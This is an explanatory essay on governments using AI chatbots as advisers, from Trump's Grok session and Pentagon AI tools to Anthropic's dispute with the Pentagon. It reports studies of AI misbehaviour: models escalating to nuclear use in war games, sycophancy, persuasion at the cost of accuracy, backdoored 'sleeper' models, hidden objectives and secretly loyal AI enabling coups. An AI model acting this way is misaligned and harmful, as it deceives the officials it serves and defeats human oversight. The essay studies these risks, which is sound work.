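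Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment the following year. They had promised to cut spending and wanted to start with Congress's own budget, though the office cost only about $22 million a year. Its critics said it was too slow, since a study could take two years and arrive after the vote. Some conservatives had also resented it since its paper on missile defence. Members of Congress still had committee staff and other research agencies, but fewer people who could tell them whether an official's technical claim was true.

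Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again, but several attempts have failed. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a larger technology team that does some of the same work.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for scoring is the strongest, because researchers could compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. But scoring covers only part of what advisers do. It could have shown that Oppenheimer's committee was right in its five-year forecast, but not whether the United States should build a weapon that would kill so many civilians.

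Controlled experiments also support sincere dissent, though most of their participants had little to lose. A mathematical proof supports using opposed advisers, but the hydrogen bomb decision and Team B both fell well short of its conditions. Truman did not let the scientists answer the Joint Chiefs, and Ford could not have known exactly how biased each side was. The case for open meetings is good, but it rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

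Removing an adviser stops them, but there is little sign that leaders use this power to remove bad advisers. Garwin's warning about the airliner was largely right. The only comparable aircraft to carry passengers for long, the British and French Concorde, was so loud that the United States banned it from flying supersonically over land. Its makers sold just 14 to airlines.

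## How do governments use AI systems as advisers now, and how sound is the advice?

In December 2025 President Trump spent hours in the Oval Office questioning Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, while Musk was visiting, according to an official who was there and spoke to TIME magazine. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces TIME's passage. Trump asked about his presidency and his legacy, and about how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro the following month.

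AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no public evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. The policy was well under way by then. In August 2025 the US government had doubled its reward for Maduro's arrest to $50 million and begun moving warships towards Venezuela. In October Trump confirmed that he had authorised covert CIA action there, and by December he was ordering strikes on boats that he said carried drugs.

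Grok's answer may have reassured Trump, but his own officials could have told him most of it. Most independent observers thought Maduro had lost the 2024 election and stayed in power by fraud. The harder question was who would govern Venezuela after him, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. According to TIME's sources, Trump saw the celebrations and concluded that Grok was ingenious. The episode may therefore have increased his trust in the chatbot more than it improved his policy on Venezuela.

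### Who keeps the transcript?

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about the session. They argued that the Presidential Records Act covers his exchanges with chatbots (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). The Act gives the United States ownership of material that a president or his advisers create or receive while carrying out official duties. A president creates the question he types and receives the answer. They made the same claim about his staff's use of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

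Raskin and Garcia also asked for a briefing by 11 November on how the White House used AI, whether anyone had entered classified information, and which companies could see the conversations. According to AFP, a White House official said the administration keeps all the records the law requires. No fuller reply appears to be public. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, noted that both men would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House. As chairmen, they could issue subpoenas.

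The official's assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the administration disputes the Presidential Records Act itself. It says that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, according to *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026). In May 2026 a federal judge ordered officials to follow the Act and preserve their text messages, according to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), a press release from CREW, one of the groups that sued. The administration appealed. The appeals judges seemed sceptical of its argument at a hearing in October, according to *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026), but they do not appear to have ruled yet.

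In March 2025 *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. The conversations were harmless, but they showed exactly what a minister had asked and what ChatGPT had answered. Historians rarely have such a record of a conversation with a human adviser unless someone took notes.

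### Drafting, summarising and advising

Most of the AI use that governments describe is clerical. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Hegseth said they could use it to do research, format documents and analyse video and images. The site began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later added Grok and ChatGPT. By February 2026 the Pentagon counted 1.1 million users.

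The British government has a set of AI tools called Humphrey, named after the scheming civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. A team that started in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, developed the tools. One of them, Redbox, summarised documents and drafted briefings, and another sorts the public's replies to consultations. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the tools ran on models from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. British officials wrote the software around the models and can switch between suppliers, but they did not train the models and cannot fully check how the training shaped the answers.

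Most of the evidence on these tools is about time saved. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, users estimated it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated about 1,000 Copilot licences over roughly the same months. Its staff reported saving time on written work, but the department found no robust evidence that they had become more productive. In a small observed test, Copilot users were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel.

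Some leaders have asked AI systems for opinions. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a business newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that Kristersson did not enter sensitive information and used the answers only as a rough guide. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026. Very little is publicly known about what it has advised.

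Even an AI tool that only summarises, rather than recommends, can act as an adviser, because a summary can decide a matter if nobody reads anything else. During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the claim was false and that someone had used AI to prepare the report.

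The sources differ on who made the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to an analyst who misidentified the cargo, while Raskin and Garcia, in their letter, blame a chatbot the analyst had relied on. Both could be true, since the analyst put the claim into an official report. CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, so outsiders can't tell how close the two navies came to a confrontation. But if the account is broadly right, the AI's contribution reached commanders as a fact in an intelligence report, not as an answer to someone who had asked a chatbot whether to board a ship. They would have found it hard to recognise as advice from an AI.

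The letter also cites a Bloomberg investigation into an American strike that killed at least 123 children at an Iranian elementary school, and quotes a finding that "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology" contributed to the strike. AFP treats this as an allegation and adds that neither this case nor the one involving the ship shows that Grok played any role.

### What models do in simulated nuclear crises

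In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, published the best-known recent test of AI judgement in a crisis. He had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

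The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. By Payne's count, about 95 per cent of the games escalated as far as battlefield nuclear weapons, and about three-quarters reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The models almost never chose all-out war deliberately, but they also never used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from small concessions to surrender. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

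GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no fixed end, and lost them. When it knew which turn would be the last, it escalated sharply as that turn approached and won most of the time. A test without a deadline can therefore make a dangerous model look restrained, and real crises often have deadlines.

These alarming results are weak evidence about advice, because the models were playing leaders who had to choose, not advisers setting out options for a human. Payne's scenarios also put them under heavy pressure, and a model may well behave differently in a war game than in a real crisis. There was no comparison group of human players, and strategists have often been more willing to use nuclear weapons in exercises than presidents have been in office.

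Max Lamparth of Stanford University and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on many of their choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them differently from the experts.

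The choice of model also affects the advice. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested several models available in 2024 on 400 foreign policy scenarios they had written. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models also tended to recommend milder action when advising Russia or China than when advising the United States or Britain. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, an official who consults one of these systems has an adviser whose bias is unknown and may depend on which country it is advising.

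All these models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of Payne's games with the strongest current models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models might escalate less, or might find better ways to win.

### Flattery and deference

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues measured it in 11 models available in 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave the models people's accounts of their own behaviour, some of which described deceiving or harming others. The models endorsed the behaviour about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did.

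Cheng and her colleagues then ran experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that trains its models to win users' approval therefore has a reason to keep some of the flattery.

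AI companies have tried to reduce sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model overly flattering. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies in its tests from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent. But these tests cover ordinary users, and a head of government asks questions that are harder to score. A leader's views are also in the news, so a model can often infer the answer he would like even if he words the question neutrally. Trump, for example, was already attacking Venezuelan boats when he asked about Maduro. Grok's answer was reasonable, but a sycophantic model would probably have given the same one.

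The harm from a model's flattery or errors depends on how readily people accept its answers. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested this in early 2026 by giving 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give confident wrong answers to some of the puzzles. Those people consulted it on more than half of the puzzles, and when they did and it was wrong, they followed its answer about four times in five.

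In the first experiment, people with the assistant did 25 percentage points better than people without it when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. If a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the assistant helps on balance when it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Almost any modern model would meet that threshold. But if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might when a navy is deciding whether to board a ship, the assistant has to be right more than about 86 per cent of the time to help on balance.

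The effect persisted under time pressure. It also persisted when the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right, although people then rejected more of the bad advice. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results describe human behaviour, and a better model would help only by making fewer mistakes.

Officials may be more careful than volunteers solving puzzles. For a 2024 article, the military technology researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to officials' work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of soldiers, a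 programme that quickly gives a million people their first experience of AI could leave many of them relying on it too much.

### Can a chatbot change its user's politics?

Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues ran the largest test of political persuasion so far, published in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Extra training for persuasion made a model's arguments up to 51 per cent more effective, and instructions on how to argue up to 27 per cent. Making a model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual helped less.

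The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. An official who asks a persuasive model for evidence may therefore get many claims, including some false ones.

Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and colleagues asked people to make a decision as well as give an opinion. Their 299 American participants, Democrats and Republicans, each played a mayor dividing money between public services. They could discuss the budget with a chatbot the researchers had instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. People moved their budgets towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The chatbot ran on an early ChatGPT model, and the participants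 had no treasurer to debate the budget with, so a real mayor would probably move less.

A supplier could use these effects deliberately. Musk had Grok changed in 2025 because he thought its answers were too politically correct, and in July it began praising Hitler, according to Raskin and Garcia's letter. A slight bias on tariffs or Taiwan would be much harder to detect than praise for Hitler, as would a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve someone other than the user. Governments can also be tempted to change a system's answers. In September 2026 the White House said it would "update" its new public chatbot after it contradicted several of Trump's claims, including his claim about the 2020 election, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated' after it debunks* (2026).

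### Where AI advice has improved decisions

Other experiments have found that AI advice helps. Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave 991 people a set of forecasting questions. Those who could consult one of two assistants using GPT-4 Turbo were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. One assistant followed good forecasting practice. The researchers had told the other to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, yet it helped about as much. People may have benefited simply from having something to argue with, or may have discounted the bad advice.

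The best field evidence on AI advice comes from medicine. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant over 39,849 patient visits. The assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so the company had an interest in the result. The assistant read the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupted only when it found a likely mistake. Clinicians could ignore its advice. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, so it is uncertain how much the avoided errors mattered.

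The same model can improve work on one task and worsen it on another. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks such as designing and launching a new product, graders rated the work of consultants with GPT-4 about 40 per cent better than the work of those without it. The researchers also set a business problem that they chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong, though nothing in the problem indicated this to the consultants. Of the consultants without AI, 84 per cent found the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

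Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. When the AI was the better judge, people often overruled it when they should not have. The experiments mostly used older and narrower systems, but improving the AI will probably not make people much better at choosing between its judgement and their own.

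None of these studies used the models that officials can consult today, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so a government that chose between them on benchmark scores would have missed this gap.

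Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. But on research tasks, the six models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. A minister's briefing depends on somebody picking those out. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so asking a model to check its own briefing may not catch these omissions.

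Epoch's staff are specialists who could recognize a good answer, and its tasks were closer to a think tank's work than to a cabinet's. The models may still be better than the help many ministers have in the middle of the night. No published study has tested this by giving some officials a current model and others their usual staff, then comparing their decisions.

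## Which lessons from human advisers apply to AI advisers?

Most experiments on AI advice give one person one system for a single task. Some researchers worry more about officials throughout a government relying on the same few systems for several years while AI rapidly changes the economy and the armed forces. The advice might shape new laws and institutions so deeply that later governments could not undo it. This would be value lock-in, in which one set of values governs a society and is very hard to change. The philosopher William MacAskill popularised the term in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His partial precedents include Confucianism, which Han emperors made official doctrine in the second century BC and most later Chinese dynasties kept.

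### How advice could lead to value lock-in

| What would have to happen | What this assumes | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system, or copies of it, advises officials throughout the government | One supplier is clearly better or cheaper, or the government standardises on it | Economists from one university in Chile's ministries |
| Leaders accept much of the advice unchecked | Events move too fast for leaders to study the questions themselves | British ministers in March 2020, in part |
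| The system's values stay the same | Each new version inherits them | None that is close, though Andrew Marshall's trainees carried on his approach |
| The advice enters laws, budgets and institutions | Governments can still pass and carry out laws at speed | Chile's pension law and McNamara's five-year plan |
| Later governments cannot correct it | Opponents never gain power, or have no independent advice when they do | None that is complete, since even Chile changed its pension system after 44 years |

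History offers good parallels for how advice gets into a government, but poor ones for the claim that nobody could later remove it.

An AI adviser's values probably would not stay fixed, because companies now replace their models every few months and often change how they behave. A new model could still inherit its predecessor's values, since a company may train each version on the same written principles or on an older model's output. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a political programme. But the experiment shows that a trait can pass from one version to the next without anyone intending it.

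The last row of the table is the hardest to believe. For advice alone to cause lock-in, later officials would have to keep asking the same system whether its earlier advice had been right, and keep believing the answer. An opposition party with a rival model or its own economists could end that reliance.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a more forceful route. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would need the consent of far fewer people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave up power after much of society turned against it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let such a regime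 manage without those people. The AI systems would have to carry out orders as well as give advice.

### What carries over from human advisers

Leaders would probably defer to AI advisers for the same reasons they deferred to human ones. Aghion and Tirole's model does not depend on the adviser being human. If rapid change leaves a ruler understanding only 10 per cent of questions well enough to settle them herself, and an AI adviser can answer 99 per cent of the rest, the adviser settles about 89 per cent of all questions.

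An AI system can also control what a leader sees. If it summarises a minister's papers, it largely determines which facts she knows, though it cannot keep other advisers away from her, as Zhao Gao kept Li Si away from the emperor. Its summaries could leave out caveats, as Cherwell's ten-line minutes left out the researchers'. Another official can compare the summary with the full papers, but only if they have time.

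The problem of flattery also applies to AI advisers, although the cause is different. Courtiers flattered a king because he could ruin them, while an AI system may flatter users because its developer trained it partly on their approval. Since an AI system has no career to lose, a developer could in principle train one to tell a president things that officials would be afraid to say.

A president might not listen to an honest AI adviser. Heads of government have rivals and subordinates who want to undermine them, so they have some reason to treat unwelcome advice as disloyal. Most also reached office by trusting their own judgment when others doubted it. Politicians often need staff who will keep quiet about an awkward fact or defend a policy they privately dislike, so an adviser that never lied would be inconvenient. A leader who finds one model too blunt can switch to another much more easily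 than President Johnson could have replaced George Ball.

If leaders ignore AI advisers, the risk of lock-in through advice falls along with the possible benefits. But leaders are unlikely to ignore all advice equally. They may follow an AI system only when it supports what they already want, which would make its influence hard to detect and not very useful.

### Three advisers or three copies?

Suppose three advisers each get one in ten yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on about one question in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies of one model, whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others, so all three may be wrong on as many as one question in ten.

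A minister who consults three advisers can't see whether they are independent or copies of one another. Three independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time will all give the right answer 72.9 per cent of the time and all give the wrong one 0.1 per cent of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1 in 730. For three equally accurate copies that always answer alike, the chance is still 1 in 10. Hearing the second and third copies should not make the minister more confident, but it may well do so.

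Real systems fall between these extremes. Copies of a model do not always give the same answer, because models generate text partly at random and officials word their questions differently. But models from different companies have learned from many of the same books and websites. Suppose three suppliers' models are right or wrong together on one question in five and make independent mistakes on the rest. All three are then wrong with a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 21 times in a thousand. That is much less often than three copies that always agree, but about 21 times as often as three independent advisers.

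Different AI advisers may make many of the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Human advisers also make mistakes together. In March 2020, SAGE's scientists misjudged how precisely restrictions could control the epidemic. But Britain's Treasury and Sweden's epidemiologists did not get their views from SAGE. One AI model could advise a minister, the treasury official who checks her figures, the legislators who question her, and the government she is negotiating with, all at the same time. Tizard found the weaknesses in Cherwell's bombing estimate because he started from the factories' record of missing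 their production targets. If both men had asked the same AI system how many bombers Britain would have, Tizard might have missed those weaknesses.

### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

The ruler in Crawford and Sobel's model knows how biased her adviser is, but a real ruler may not. In April 1974, West German police arrested Günter Guillaume, a personal aide to Chancellor Willy Brandt, as an East German spy. Guillaume had passed a security check despite doubts about his past. Brandt resigned about two weeks after the arrest. Guillaume mainly passed information to East Berlin, and there is little sign that he changed Brandt's policies, but his case shows that an adviser can work beside a head of government for years while serving someone else.

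Every AI adviser has at least one other party behind it, the company that trained it. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) notes that a company could deliberately make an AI adviser steer users towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. The paper suggests certifying AI advisers, much as some countries certify financial advisers, and designing them to justify every recommendation in detail. A detailed justification would help a user find a bad argument, but it would help less if the adviser can write a convincing argument for either side.

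A company could also build a secret loyalty into its model. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave models a simpler hidden disposition by training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it on purpose, so the experiment does not suggest that any company has done this to a product.

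Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. If AI systems had replaced most of a company's researchers, its chief executive could order the systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, without any employee finding out. That generation could then do the same to its successors. Davidson told AXRP that a coup might succeed if only a tenth of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal and the rest did nothing in a crisis. He bases this on research on human coups, in which soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so a small force can succeed if it convinces everyone else that it has already won.

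Unintended biases may be more common than planted ones. Models are trained on vast amounts of text and on many people's judgments of their answers, so developers may not know about a bias such as the tendency to recommend milder action to Russia than to the United States. Human advisers often fail to see their own biases too, but their longtime colleagues usually have some idea of them.

Forethought also warns that a few officials or executives might keep the best AI strategic adviser for themselves, which would be dangerous even if the adviser had no bias. Davidson thinks this could give a president trying to remove limits on his own power a large advantage over the courts and legislators resisting him. The Air Force once kept RAND's first bomber study from the Navy, but that study concerned a single question, while a much stronger AI system could help its owner with every question at once.

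Forethought says in its April 2025 report that these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. The report explains how an AI-enabled coup could work, but there is no record of such coups from which to estimate how likely one is.

### The case for trustworthy AI advisers

Good advice from AI systems could reach every government at once, just as bad advice could. In his blog essay *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that such advice could help prevent a catastrophe. He is mainly concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design more capable successors at an accelerating rate.

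Goldhaber sets three conditions. People must trust their AI advisers, the advisers must deserve it by using reliable methods to find out what is true, and they must share enough of those methods for people and governments to trust each other's reasoning. If these conditions were met and an intelligence explosion was dangerous, the advisers would warn everyone, and everyone would know that everyone else had heard the same warning. Governments that feared losing a race might each have reason to sabotage the others, but their advisers could show them an agreement that left all of them safer and suggest ways to check for cheating. Goldhaber insists that developers must not build the conclusion into the advisers, because nobody would have reason to trust an adviser designed to promote a policy.

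A network of scientists set some precedent for this when its shared advice helped governments agree to control ozone-depleting chemicals. RAND's argument for protecting both superpowers' nuclear forces also made sense to each side.

Goldhaber lists many reasons for doubt, including flattery, companies' incentive to play down the risks of their own products, and the possibility that wise advisers will take longer to build than merely clever ones. He also worries that people may gradually lose control of their own decisions. Perhaps the hardest problem on his list is checking whether the advice is good. An AI system can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a day, so it can build a much longer record than any human adviser. But a good record on questions whose answers are soon known is weaker evidence that its advice will be good on a decision a government makes only once, and an adviser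 with a secret loyalty could answer honestly until that decision arrived.

His third condition also has a drawback. The more AI advisers share their methods, the more easily rival governments can trust each other's conclusions, but the more likely the advisers are to all make the same mistake. Advisers that reached the same answer using different data and methods would be more convincing but harder to build.

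### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 American courts had to consider how far a developer may limit and shape the AI system a government uses. Anthropic supplied its model, Claude, to the Defense Department under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop its limits. If Anthropic refused, it could lose a $200 million contract or have the Pentagon label it a "supply-chain risk", which would restrict military contractors' use of Claude.

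Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth applied the label under two separate laws. OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

The quarrel was about Claude's training as well as the contract terms. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values the model should have. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objecting to a company having "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". The article points out that the military was still using Claude at the time.

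At a hearing in July, the government's lawyer argued that the army can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot look inside an AI model like Claude in the same way, and that every update might contain a restriction Anthropic had not disclosed. According to Parloff (2026) in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyer replied that this was true of every company making advanced AI. He added that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything it wanted instead of arguing openly about the terms.

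The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under one of the two laws. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it, and had no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. That law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails, and the majority held that the person's motives were irrelevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that when Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

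Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, agrees with her and argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably do so, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

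The majority was right that whoever trains a model influences what it will do, and governments have good reason to worry about that. But replacing Anthropic does not remove the problem, because the company that replaces it also trains its own models. Anthropic had stated its two limits in the contract, so they were much less like a secret loyalty than an undisclosed bias would be.

The government's solution also has a risk. Forethought wants developers to put rules against helping with coups into their government contracts. A clause permitting any lawful use would not authorise a coup, which is illegal, but a president can weaken the limits on his power through steps that are each arguably legal. Davidson thinks current law might even allow the government to program military robots to obey the president alone. Developers can't act as a check on the government if every supplier has to accept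 whatever it considers lawful, but letting them refuse means that unelected companies will limit what an elected government does.

### How well might the proposed safeguards work?

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Team B's failure suggests that rival advisers are of little use unless they can answer each other. Buying from several suppliers would protect a government against one company's secret loyalty better than against mistakes that all the suppliers' models share. The protection would be weaker if the government excluded any supplier that would not accept the same terms as the others.

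Audits for secret loyalties have had one encouraging test. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model and could not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. Enthoven's staff likewise needed the Army's calculations as well as its conclusions to find the weak point in its case for missile defence. A government that only rents access to a model is in a position closer to the fourth team's. The teams also knew there was something to find, but anyone who planted a real secret loyalty would hide it from the auditors.

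Records of AI advisers could be much more useful than records of human ones, because auditors can put an old question to a preserved copy of an AI model with one detail changed. Transcripts of Kissinger's telephone calls helped historians, but nobody can ask the Kissinger of 1973 what he would have advised if Nixon had been in the room. Auditors could ask an AI model a hundred times whether to strike a country after telling it that the president favours a strike, and another hundred times after telling it that he opposes one. If the model recommended a strike 80 times when told he was in favour and 30 times when told he was opposed, the president's opinion was probably shaping the advice.

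This would be a better test of an adviser's honesty than historians usually have. It would not show whether the advice had changed the president's decision, because nobody can rerun that decision without the advice. Companies would also have to keep old models in working order, and a model might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested. The test depends on officials keeping the conversations, and the White House is already disputing in court whether it has to keep its records.

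Nobody can impeach an AI system, but a law could hold officials responsible for relying on one, much as England held ministers responsible for the acts of a king it could not put on trial. The law could require an official to sign each important decision that relied on AI advice, rule out "the system recommended it" as a defence, and make loss of office the penalty. Parliament repealed a similar rule for privy councillors before it took effect, so officials may resist this one. Strafford's warning also applies, since officials who could be punished for honest mistakes might avoid useful advice.

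Expiry dates would make governments reconsider laws they had passed in a hurry on an AI system's advice. A law with an expiry date ends unless its supporters win a vote to keep it, so its opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it. MPs renewed the powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act at every vote, but the Act did end. An expiry date would make less difference to a law like Chile's pension reform, because it soon gave millions of people their own accounts. Reviewers who consult the same model that recommended an expiring law may also get the same answer.

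Several of these safeguards depend on having human staff who can disagree. In October 1973 Schlesinger's agreement mattered because he had his own legal authority over the armed forces and his own advisers. Charlan Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincere dissent makes people think harder than assigned dissent, so instructing an AI system to play devil's advocate may be a poor substitute. The Song emperor Shenzong never banned criticism of Wang Anshi, but within a few years most of the leading critics had left the court. A modern government could also lose its critics without deciding to, if it stopped hiring junior analysts because AI systems did their work more cheaply. It would then have few people who had learned to do the calculations themselves, and might not notice until it needed them to check an answer.
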